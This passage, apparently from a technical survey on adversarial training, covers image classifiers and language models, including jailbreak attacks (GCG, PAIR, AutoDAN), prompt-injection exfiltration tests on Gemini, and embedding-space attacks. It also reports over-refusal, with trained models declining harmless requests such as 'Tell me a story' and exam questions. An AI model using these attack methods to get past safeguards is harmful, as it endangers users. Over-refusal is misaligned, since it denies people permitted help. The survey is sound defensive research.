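They also needed a better ℓ1 attack, because the ℓ1 version of PGD changes only one pixel value per step. Their replacement changes the small share of values with the largest gradients. When this share stayed fixed during training, the network overfitted to that version of the attack, so they varied the share at random.

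On MNIST, the limits were 0.3 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ1. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all three kinds of attack:

| Trained on | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1 attacks | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
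| ℓ2 attacks | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three, "avg" | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| All three, "max" | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

If the three kinds of robustness did not conflict, a single network could match the best score in each column and withstand all three attacks on up to 71.8% of images. The actual result was about 50%, on a dataset that many researchers considered easy.

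Part of the shortfall comes from gradient masking. Both combined networks learned thresholds to resist ℓ∞ attacks, and these thresholds masked the gradients that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training follow. Oddly, the ℓ∞-trained network did better against ℓ2 PGD than the network trained on that attack (78.1% compared with 74.7%). The ℓ2-trained network had reached a worse solution to its own training problem, which happened to give it real robustness.

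The conflict was milder on CIFAR-10, where the limits were 4/255 for ℓ∞ and about 7.8 for ℓ1. The "max" network withstood both attacks on 61.1% of images. Without any conflict, the figure would have been at most 66.2%. The network classified every attacked training image correctly, so the difficulty was in generalizing that robustness to new images.

An attacker can also mix two kinds of change, for example by using half the allowed rotation and shift together with half the ℓ∞ limit. On MNIST, a network trained on both kinds had 83.8% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one and 62.6% when the attacker could mix them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Even a complete list of the individual kinds of attack would therefore leave out their combinations.

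Maini and colleagues replied that the training method was partly to blame for the poor results. The "max" strategy runs three separate attacks, and none of them can use the space that the other two norms allow. Their multi steepest descent (MSD) merges the attacks into one inner loop:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation.
2. From that point, take one step suited to each norm, and project each result back into the ball for its own norm.
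3. Keep the result with the highest loss, and start the next step from there.

For example, suppose the gradient for a three-pixel image is (2.0, −0.3, 0.01) and each step has size 0.1. The ℓ∞ step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which changes every pixel by the same amount. The ℓ2 step follows the gradient and is about (0.099, −0.015, 0.0005). The ℓ1 step is (0.1, 0, 0), which changes only the most sensitive pixel. An attack can begin with faint changes everywhere and later concentrate on a few pixels if that raises the loss more.

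With the same MNIST limits as Tramèr and Boneh, MSD reached 58.4% accuracy against all three norms at once, compared with 42.1% for "max" and 34.9% for "avg" in Maini and colleagues' runs. Tramèr and Boneh had reported higher figures for "max" and "avg", but the two groups used different training runs and test attacks. MSD was also easier to tune. About 40% of its runs exceeded 50% accuracy, while only 10% of the "max" runs exceeded 40%. The MSD network had fewer threshold filters, which probably explains why gradient-free attacks did less damage to it.

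On CIFAR-10, with limits of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, MSD reached 47.0% accuracy against all three, compared with 40.6% for "avg" and 34.9% for "max". Its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks alone was 48.0%, less than three points below that of a network trained only on them. A better inner maximisation can thus avoid much of the drop in accuracy that Tramèr and Boneh observed, but it doesn't help against attacks left out of training.

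### ImageNet-UA

Measuring robustness to unseen attacks requires attacks that developers agree not to train on. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, assembled six of them into a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. It assumes that a defender may have trained on ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks and tests the network on these:

- ℓ1 changes to the pixels.
- Elastic, which warps the picture by moving pixels along a smooth pattern.
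- JPEG, which alters the frequency values that JPEG files store in place of pixels.
- Fog, which adjusts the settings of an algorithm for drawing fog.
- Snow, which chooses the brightness and direction of simulated snowflakes.
- Gabor, which covers the picture with striped noise and adjusts features such as the direction of the stripes.

Each attack optimises its settings to make the network give a chosen wrong label. This optimisation matters more than how heavy the weather is. Light snow placed by an attacker caused more errors than heavy random snow.

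The benchmark tests a network against each attack at six strengths. The score is the sum of the six accuracies divided by the corresponding sum for the best networks trained on that attack, multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means the network does as well as if its trainers had known the attack in advance. Testing at only one strength can be misleading. For example, one ℓ2-trained network seemed to resist Elastic when the warping was slight but failed when it was stronger.

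Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. These are some of their results:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Mean score on the six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
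| ℓ2, ε = 2,400/255 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training clearly helps against attacks not used in training, since even the lowest score for an adversarially trained network in the table is more than twice the score of ordinary training. But the best mean score is only about half of what training on each attack would achieve. A higher score on the attack used in training can also come with a lower score on others. Raising the ℓ∞ limit from 4/255 to 16/255 added 17 points to the ℓ∞ score but took almost 5 from the mean on unseen attacks. A ranking based only on ℓ∞ robustness would place the network with the larger limit higher.

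A later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) expanded the benchmark. According to *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to new attacks, the expanded set has 18 attacks outside the ℓp norms, but the main evaluation uses eight of them at three strengths to save computation. A defence is less likely to do well by chance against a wider range of attacks, though people who design defences gradually become familiar with any published set.

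### Perceptual distance as the perturbation set

In 2020, Laidlaw and colleagues changed the definition of S instead of adding more attacks. Their perceptual adversarial training limits how different the attacked image looks from the original, as measured by a distance called LPIPS. LPIPS is computed by running both images through a trained neural network and comparing its hidden activations. A slight warp or colour shift can change many pixel values a lot but these activations only a little, so one limit can allow many kinds of attack. The min-max objective stays the same, but the inner maximisation becomes harder because the limit depends on a neural network.

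Networks trained this way resisted ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, changes of colour and small spatial distortions, none of which was used in training. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, suggest that this result is less impressive than it looks, because the LPIPS attack used in training was the strongest of those tested and its perturbation set contained a large part of the others. The network had therefore trained on many of the changes those attacks make.

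The method therefore assumes that the unknown attack changes the image only a little, as measured by the chosen distance. This is sensible for an attacker who must avoid being noticed by people, but it does not cover an obvious sticker or thick fog. *Position* points out that most research on unseen attacks has the same gap. The defence also relies on LPIPS agreeing with human judgement, even on images that an attacker has optimised.

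### Regularisation and a bound on the gap

Dai and colleagues asked when robustness to a known attack should extend to a stronger, unknown one. They split the network into a feature extractor h, which produces the hidden activations, and a final classifier, which turns these into label scores. For a perturbation set N, they define the variation as

V(h, N) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over x₁, x₂ ∈ N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

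Here N(x) is the set of allowed versions of image x, so V is the largest distance the attacker can create between the activations of two versions of the same image, averaged over images.

Let S be the set of perturbations used in training and T the larger set available to the unknown attacker. Dai and colleagues proved that the average worst-case loss over T exceeds the one over S by at most ρ · σ · V(h, T), where V(h, T) is the variation over T. The constant σ limits how fast the label scores can change as the activations change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change as the scores change. Small changes in the activations can therefore cause only small changes in the loss. If ρ = 1, σ = 2 and the variation is 0.1, the average worst-case loss over T is at most 0.2 higher than over S.

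Nobody can compute V(h, T) without knowing T, so Dai and colleagues assume that a function links V(h, S) to V(h, T), so that a small variation over S implies a limited variation over T. They add V(h, S) to the training loss as a penalty. Latent adversarial training, in which the attacker perturbs the activations directly, can also make a network less sensitive to such changes.

On CIFAR-10 and two other datasets, the penalty could improve robustness to unseen attacks. Adding it to perceptual training raised accuracy under LPIPS attacks by 21%. *Position* reports that stronger regularisation of this kind also lowers clean accuracy, and that researchers still know little about which attacks a given defence will work against.

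The formal setting assumes that T contains all of S, which is a strong assumption about the unknown attack. On CIFAR-10, for example, the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 does not contain the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, so the setting does not cover a defender who trains on ℓ∞ attacks and then meets a purely ℓ2 attacker. It does cover an attacker who can choose either kind, but even then the assumed link between the two variations could be so weak that the bound is useless.

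### Updating the network as attacks appear

A defender who cannot predict new attacks may still be able to respond to them. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) considers a network already in use when researchers discover a new attack. The defender tolerates a higher loss for a limited period after the discovery, but by the end of that period the network must have a low loss against the worst of the attacks known so far.

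Training from scratch on every known attack would take too long, so continual robust training begins with ordinary adversarial training and fine-tunes the network whenever a new attack appears. In the experiments, initial training took 100 passes over the data and each update took 10. But fine-tuning on a new attack tends to weaken robustness to earlier ones.

The proposed remedy is a penalty on how far an attack can move the label scores:

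R = average over images of [ max over x′ ∈ C(x) of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂ ]

Here C(x) is the set of images that the current training attack may produce, and f(x) is the list of scores that the network converts to probabilities. The penalty resembles the second term of TRADES, but uses the straight-line distance between scores instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between probabilities. To save time, training estimates the maximum with a single attack step.

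The theory behind it compares two attacks. The difference between their average losses is at most

M · average over images of (d₁ + d₂) + D

where d₁ and d₂ are the furthest that each attack can move the scores, M limits how fast the loss changes with the scores, and D is an allowance for estimating the averages from a finite sample. With 10,000 images, a loss between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, D is about 0.014. Unlike the 2022 bound, this one does not require either attack's perturbation set to contain the other's. Before the new attack appears, however, the defender can reduce only the distance for the known attack. If the new attack moves the scores a long way, the bound allows a large increase in loss.

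The experiments covered 12 types of attack in more than 100 combinations. In a sequence that included ℓ2 attacks, spatial distortions and colour changes, the penalty raised accuracy against the worst of these three by 5.48%. A penalty based on random noise, which needs less computation, also helped during initial training. It could not replace the attack-based penalty during fine-tuning, where the attack-based penalty improved worst-case accuracy by up to 7.85%.

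Continual training requires the fewest assumptions about what the unknown attack looks like, but someone must first discover the attack and turn it into a procedure for generating training images. It therefore offers little protection against an attacker who keeps a successful method secret. Until the update finishes, the model has only whatever robustness to the attack its initial training provided.

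## Training language models on adversarial prompts

Most attacks on image classifiers follow a gradient in small steps and stay within a fixed distance of the original image. Neither the small steps nor the distance limit carries over directly to text. Tokens are discrete, so the attacker has to try replacements, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to fill 20 positions.

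No norm measures whether two texts mean the same thing. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. Often the attacker doesn't need to preserve meaning. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse, and Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) point out in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of attacks on language models, that someone attempting one can send any input. The perturbation set therefore has no bound, and training aims to prevent certain outputs whatever the input, rather than to keep outputs steady under small input changes as it does for an image classifier.

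### The objective for text

The loss must now measure how likely the model is to give a harmful answer. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, write the problem for an attacker who adds a suffix s of m tokens to a harmful request x:

s* = argmin over s ∈ Vᵐ of [ −log p_θ(y_harm | x + s) ]

min over θ of α · E[ −log p_θ(y_refuse | x + s*) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −log p_θ(y′ | x′) ]

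V is the vocabulary, and x + s is the request followed by the suffix. In the first line, the attacker looks for the suffix that makes a chosen harmful answer, y_harm, most likely. In the second, the defender trains the model to give a refusal, y_refuse, to the attacked request and good answers, y′, to ordinary instructions, x′. Without the term for ordinary instructions, the model could minimize the loss by refusing everything. The weight α, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms.

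The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.072 and the attacker's loss is 2.63. A suffix that raises only the first probability, to 0.9, lowers the loss to 0.43.

The attacker and defender no longer compete over a single number, because the model might give neither the chosen harmful answer, y_harm, nor the refusal. A real attacker would also be satisfied with many other harmful answers. A person or another model therefore has to judge whether an attack has succeeded, and that judgment can be wrong.

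### An early test with human attackers

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used people as both attackers and judges. Their system had to continue a story by one sentence without introducing an injury to any character. One language model wrote candidate sentences. A smaller one, the classifier, estimated the chance that each contained an injury, and the system discarded any that scored above a threshold. The group adversarially trained only the classifier, which failed when it accepted a sentence with an injury as safe.

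The classifier began with 166,210 labelled snippets of fan fiction. The group then added adversarial examples from three sources, one per round, and retrained it each time:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 snippets by hand, trying to describe an injury that the classifier scored below 5%.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these, which produced 12,514 more snippets that the classifier accepted.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool, for another 4,904. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

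People then relabelled everything and found injuries in 46% of the handwritten snippets but only 21% of the paraphrases. A text attack needs a judge because an automatic paraphrase can easily remove the injury.

Contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to fool the original classifier without the tool and 13 minutes with it. After all three rounds, they needed 44 minutes without the tool and 26 minutes with it. Ziegler and colleagues removed one ordinary snippet for each adversarial one they added, to rule out an effect of having more data.

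Adversarial training did not visibly worsen the classifier's performance on ordinary text. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in about 100,000 new snippets, though so few misses can't rule out a real difference. Much of this reliability came from a strict threshold of about 0.18%, at which the classifiers also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets. This was acceptable because the system could write another sentence, and raters judged the filtered stories to be almost as good as unfiltered ones.

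The remaining failures were mostly less blatant. In a sample of ten attacks on the original classifier, the worst mentioned a character's missing hand. The worst in the final classifier's sample had a character meet her father in the afterlife, which only implied that he had died. One researcher rated the samples without knowing which classifier each came from. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found failures with direct injuries, so the 26 minutes partly reflect how the contractors worked. Most attacks on the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so training had apparently left old weaknesses in place rather than creating new ones.

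### R2D2 and its pool of prompts

Human attackers are too slow to supply a new attack at every update of the weights. Automated attacks were slow too. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search that uses gradients to suggest which tokens to replace, took 20 minutes per prompt on a model with 7 billion weights. Mazeika and colleagues reduced the cost with an idea from "free" adversarial training, which starts each attack from an earlier perturbation. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), keeps a pool of 180 adversarial prompts and never attacks from scratch at each update:

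1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Improve each one with five GCG steps against the current weights, and keep the results in the pool.
3. Update the weights on these prompts and on ordinary conversations.
4. After every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool so that the prompts stay varied.

The weight update uses the sum of three losses. The "away" loss, −log(1 − p), penalises the probability p of the harmful answer the attack targets. It is 2.30 when p is 0.9 but only 0.11 when p is 0.1, so it has much less effect once that answer is unlikely. The "toward" loss raises the probability of a fixed refusal. The third is the usual loss on ordinary conversations.

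The full run of 500 updates took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Attacking eight prompts from scratch at every update would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours for the attacks alone.

GCG's attack success rate, the share of attempts that got the harmful output, was 5.9% on the resulting model, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% on Llama 2 13B Chat. Those two models had the lowest average success rates across all the attacks in the benchmark, and the R2D2 model had the third lowest. Every attack succeeded less often on it than on a comparable model trained without R2D2, but the reductions were smaller for attacks unlike GCG, including two in which another language model writes and refines readable prompts. As with images, training on one kind of attack gave only partial protection against others. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on a test of conversational ability, compared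 with 6.5 for a standard model built on the same base.

### Short suffixes against long ones

Longer suffixes make stronger attacks, and they also take longer to find. Fu and colleagues asked how long the training suffixes need to be, starting with a model simple enough for a proof. It is a transformer, the architecture of modern language models, reduced to one linear layer. Its prompt contains N solved examples of a regression problem, each a list of d numbers with its answer, followed by an unsolved one. The attacker appends M more solved examples and may shift the numbers in each by a limited ℓ2 distance. With M_train such examples in training and M_test in the attack, the model's worst-case error is at most

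O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

where O(·) leaves out constant factors. Only the last term depends on the suffix lengths. It stays the same if M_test grows with the square of M_train, so doubling the training length is enough to cover attacks four times as long. The result is an upper bound for a toy problem, and it assumes that the suffix isn't much longer than the rest of the prompt. It doesn't show how long a suffix any real language model can withstand.

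The group trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG, using suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. GCG's success rate rose with √M_test/M_train, where M_test and M_train are the suffix lengths used in the attack and in training, with correlations above 0.7 on all five models. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced success rates by at least 30% in every setting, even against 120-token suffixes, and took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

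The relationship was less consistent for other suffix attacks. For two of them, this was mostly because training had already pushed success rates close to zero, leaving little variation to correlate. A more important limit was that longer training suffixes didn't help against an attack that used no suffixes, in which another language model wrote and refined the prompts. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered this attack's success rate from 84% to 42% on one model and from 71% to 25% on another, while training on 50-token suffixes gave 55% and 26%. The longer suffixes better prepared the models for suffix attacks, which this attacker wasn't using. Training also made the models' ordinary answers somewhat worse.

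### Attackers that learn

A language model can play the attacker and improve through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that it earns higher scores. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one model play both attacker and defender. The model first rewrites a request to get past the defences, then answers the rewritten request without seeing the reasoning it produced as the attacker. A separate judge model scores the exchange, and the result is used to train the model in both roles.

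In its simplest form, the game is

min over π_A of max over π_D of E[ r(a, b) ]

where the attacker π_A writes prompt a, the defender π_D replies with b, and the score r runs from −1 to 1. Liu and colleagues proved that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The proof needs a refusal to score exactly zero and an unsafe answer to score below zero. Suppose some prompt still drew an unsafe answer at equilibrium. The attacker could send it every time, so the average score would have to be negative. But the defender could then raise the average to zero by refusing everything, which contradicts the equilibrium.

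The guarantee covers even attacks that nobody has thought of, which no result based on a fixed list of attacks can do. But it depends on reaching an equilibrium and on having a judge that never mistakes a harmful answer for a safe one, and training ensures neither. The rewards used in the experiments also differ from those in the theorem. Half the original requests were harmless, and the attacker could win by getting the defender to refuse one, which discourages the defender from refusing everything.

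Training the attacker alongside the defender helped. On one set of jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate against a model with 14 billion weights fell from 74.2% to 50.5% after reinforcement learning on fixed attacks, and to 37.2% after self-play. Both methods also included training on ordinary conversations. The model trained on fixed attacks soon achieved near-perfect results on them, much as FGSM-trained models do on FGSM examples, but these results generalised less well. Self-play also made the attacks more varied. Against a fixed defender, the attacker used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. Self-play alone took 44–48% longer than training on fixed attacks.

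The model also kept answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. After self-play, a Llama model with 8 billion weights still answered about 95% of them, while a version trained against attacks on its hidden activations answered 0.4%. But self-play had used only single-turn attacks, and an attacker who spread the attempt over several turns still succeeded 66% of the time against the 14-billion-weight model, down from 76%.

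### Prompt injection

A prompt injection attack hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email or web page. The user has done nothing wrong, so the model should ignore the hidden instructions and carry on with the user's task rather than refuse it. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), companies and academic researchers commonly defend against these attacks by running an automated search for successful injections, then training the model on them.

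Google DeepMind used such training for its Gemini 2.5 model, as Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They wrote varied conversations in which the model uses tools such as email and has access to invented private data, then added injections that automated attacks had found to work. To get the right responses, they ran the model with an extra warning in its prompt and discarded any response that still followed the injection. They then trained Gemini 2.5 on the remaining responses without the warning, and also used reinforcement learning.

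The test measured whether an attacker could get the model to send out a user's passport number. The attacks adapted to each model separately. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (readable text) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic (readable text) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
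| Beam Search (random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Success rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points, but most of that drop came from the random-token attack. The strongest attack still nearly always worked when delivered through the calendar. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made the readable attacks harder to stop, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow injected ones better.

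Gemini 2.5 would have looked far more robust if it had been tested only with old attacks. Injections made against Gemini 2.0 worked 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The group also found that adversarial training worked better alongside other defences. Adding the warning back to Gemini 2.5's prompt lowered the calendar attack's success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 with the warning. The group saw no noticeable loss of general ability, but they don't consider adversarial training sufficient by itself.

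Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, report much larger gains. They started from Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that trains on injections built from a fixed template. That defence stops nearly all injections of that kind, but attacks that adapt to it succeed about 90% of the time or more. Their first change was to attack the current weights throughout training. For each example, another language model tried 240 injections, using feedback from a judge, and they trained on the best one. This took 18 hours on 16 GPUs for an 8-billion-weight model. They also tried attacking the embeddings, which was faster but ineffective.

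The second change was to the loss. Meta-SecAlign learns from pairs of responses to an injected input x_inj, a good one y_w that does the user's task and a bad one y_l that follows the injection. Its loss keeps the model close to the undefended model π₀ on x_inj, exactly where π₀ behaves badly. SecPO compares the model instead with π₀'s behaviour on the clean input, before anyone added the injection:

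−log σ( β · log[π_θ(y_w | x_inj) / π₀(y_w | x_clean)] − β · log[π_θ(y_l | x_inj) / π₀(y_l | x_clean)] )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β is 0.1 in the experiments. The change gives more weight to injections that worked on the undefended model. For example, if an injection lowers the probability of the good response from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises that of the bad one from 0.001 to 0.5, SecPO gives the pair a weight of 0.69 at the start of training, while the old loss gives every pair 0.5. An injection with no effect on the undefended model would get 0.5 under SecPO too.

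Chen and colleagues tested the 8-billion-weight model with three adaptive attacks that training hadn't used. Two of the attacks tried up to 800 times per example and counted as successful if any attempt worked. The attacks' average success rate was 89.6% against Meta-SecAlign and 10.5% against the new method. Both changes contributed to the lower rate, and average performance on ordinary tasks didn't fall.

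They then reused the injections to train a different model with 27 billion weights, without running any new attacks. The average attack success rate was again low, at 9.2%, compared with 92.6% for Meta-SecAlign. The strength of the training attacks may therefore matter more than whether they are tailored to the model being trained. If so, the method would take much less computation to apply. On a separate set of tasks that involve tools, the adaptive attack succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign.

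The paper says that nobody had previously reported success with adversarial training against prompt injection, although the Gemini report had described a partial success. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the newer tests label the untrusted text for the model and their main attacks are run without access to its weights.

Chen and colleagues consider attackers trained by reinforcement learning too expensive for most laboratories to use in the training loop. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes a simpler two-stage method that first trains an attacker against a frozen model and then trains the defender. *PIPETTE* notes that a trained attacker can still settle on a few repetitive injections, so its success rate alone doesn't show whether it is useful for training a defender.

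### The current state of trained-in defences

Fine-tuning, which includes adversarial training, is among the most common defences in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026). It adds almost no overhead when the model answers a prompt, but developers need access to the weights and must repeat the training for each model. Xu and colleagues also find that defences are far fewer and less varied than attacks, partly because an attacker needs only one method that works.

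In tests, recent commercial models also resisted fixed attacks better than adaptive ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers three Anthropic models and 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks, and fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. Attacks that adapted to the model's responses still succeeded often enough for the study to call the models reliably breakable. Newer versions weren't always more robust. The study tested finished models, so its results don't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of other safety training.

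A success rate also counts a vague or useless answer the same as a set of working instructions. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) train models to fail less dangerously. Their loss preserves ordinary abilities while penalising both harmful answers and "honeypots", which look harmful to an automated judge but have no practical use. An extra term makes a honeypot more likely than a usable harmful answer if the model fails to refuse. In most settings, the training also lowered the average jailbreak success rate. An attacker who gets an answer then needs a stronger judge, or a person, to tell whether it is useful.

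## Perturbing a language model's embeddings and hidden layers

Training a language model on attacked prompts takes a lot of compute, mainly because the attacker must search over discrete tokens. An attacker who changes the model's embeddings or hidden activations can instead use PGD, as with images. Chatbot users can only send text, so this attack is mainly a training tool. Training with it is useful only if the resulting robustness carries over to real prompts.

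### Embeddings as a substitute for text

The attack adds a perturbation δᵢ to the embedding of each token in the prompt and limits the ℓ2 norm of each δᵢ to ε. Each PGD step takes one forward pass to compute the probability of a harmful answer and one backward pass to find how to change each embedding to raise that probability, so ten steps take 20 passes. GCG, the token-replacement search, needs far more because the attacker has to run the model on each candidate replacement. R2D2, the GCG-based training method, runs five GCG steps on a prompt at each update, which Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) count as 2,570 passes in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*.

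Real prompts are isolated points in the space of embeddings. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, with "cat" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1), a distance of 1.41 apart. An attacker who can move an embedding by at most 0.1 can shift "cat" to (0.95, 0.08), which is not the embedding of any token, but cannot reach "dog". Most perturbed embeddings therefore correspond to no valid text, as *MIXAT* (2025) points out.

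With no limit on δ, the attacker could reach every real prompt of the same length, along with many states that no prompt produces. A model that withstood this attack would also withstand all those prompts. The attack is a relaxation of the text attack because it drops the requirement that the result be text. Simko and colleagues therefore use embedding attacks as stress tests that approximate the strongest possible text attack. No model has come close to withstanding the unlimited attack. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it broke every model they trained, which at least showed that the models weren't masking their gradients.

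Training uses a small limit instead, so the guarantee no longer holds. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε as low as 5% of the average size of a token embedding, which is usually too little to turn one token into another. Unlike a suffix attack, their attack also never adds tokens. The perturbed prompts therefore overlap little with real jailbreaks, and only experiments can show whether training on these prompts protects against the jailbreaks.

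### CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues call their method continuous adversarial training (CAT). For a harmful request x with embeddings E(x), it solves

δ* = argmin over ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε of [ −log p_θ(y_harm | E(x) + δ) ]

min over θ of E[ −log p_θ(y_refuse | E(x) + δ*) + log p_θ(y_harm | E(x) + δ*) ] + E[ −log p_θ(y′ | x′) ]

This objective closely follows the one for text attacks, with a limited perturbation in place of the suffix. Like R2D2, CAT lowers the probability of the harmful answer. The term that does this, log p_θ(y_harm | E(x) + δ*), can fall without limit as the probability approaches zero. In early runs it dominated training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. CAT therefore gives almost no weight to either the refusal term or the harmful-answer term once that term is low enough.

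A second version, CAPO, needs no ordinary instructions. It adapts a method for learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and compares the model with its original version, θ₀:

h = log[ p_θ(y_refuse | E(x) + δ*) / p_θ₀(y_refuse | x) ] − log[ p_θ(y_harm | E(x) + δ*) / p_θ₀(y_harm | x) ]

min over θ of E[ (h − 1/(2β))² ]

For example, suppose the original model gives the refusal a probability of 0.5 and the harmful answer 0.1. If the attack reverses these probabilities in the model being trained, h is −3.2. With β = 0.25 the target for h is 2, so the loss is about 27. If training raises the refusal to 0.6 under attack and lowers the harmful answer to 0.04, h rises to 1.1 and the loss falls to 0.8. The loss grows again if h exceeds 2, which keeps the model near its original behaviour. The original model receives the request without the perturbation, because perturbing its input too made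 training unstable. Chen and colleagues later made the same choice in SecPO, their defence against prompt injection.

Xhonneux and colleagues counted 165.6 million forward and backward passes in total for R2D2, about 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. The practical saving is smaller than these counts suggest. Xhonneux and colleagues assumed that R2D2 attacked 32 prompts at each of 2,000 updates, but Mazeika and colleagues described eight prompts and 500 updates, about a sixteenth as much work. *MIXAT* estimates that training Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion weights, costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT.

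Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models with text attacks on 40 harmful requests. Besides GCG, they used AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR, in which another language model writes and refines the prompts. The last column is a score out of 10 for ordinary conversation.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 8.14 |
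| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 6.74 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 5.81 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 7.28 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 5.51 |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 5.74 |

Robustness to small changes in embeddings clearly carried over to GCG and AutoDAN, but less reliably to PAIR, which rewrites the whole request. Every trained model also got worse at conversation. With only 40 requests, one request changes a success rate by 2.5 points, so small differences mean little.

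The robustness comes from the perturbations rather than the extra fine-tuning. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma, a model with 2 billion weights, on the CAPO loss without any attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. It fell by 52.5 points when they trained with ten attack steps, and by 62.5 with one large step. The model did not show the collapse that one-step attacks can cause in image classifiers, but this was a single model tested with a single attack.

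Some of the apparent robustness came from the wording of the training requests, which were mostly commands. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but explained how to build a bomb when asked politely. Of 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, it answered only 42.5%, while the CAT version of Phi-3-Mini answered 65% and the CAT version of Zephyr answered nearly all. Standard knowledge tests can miss this problem because they usually leave out the markers that indicate a conversation. When Xhonneux and colleagues restored the markers, the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217 of 5,700 exam questions and the R2D2 model refused 308.

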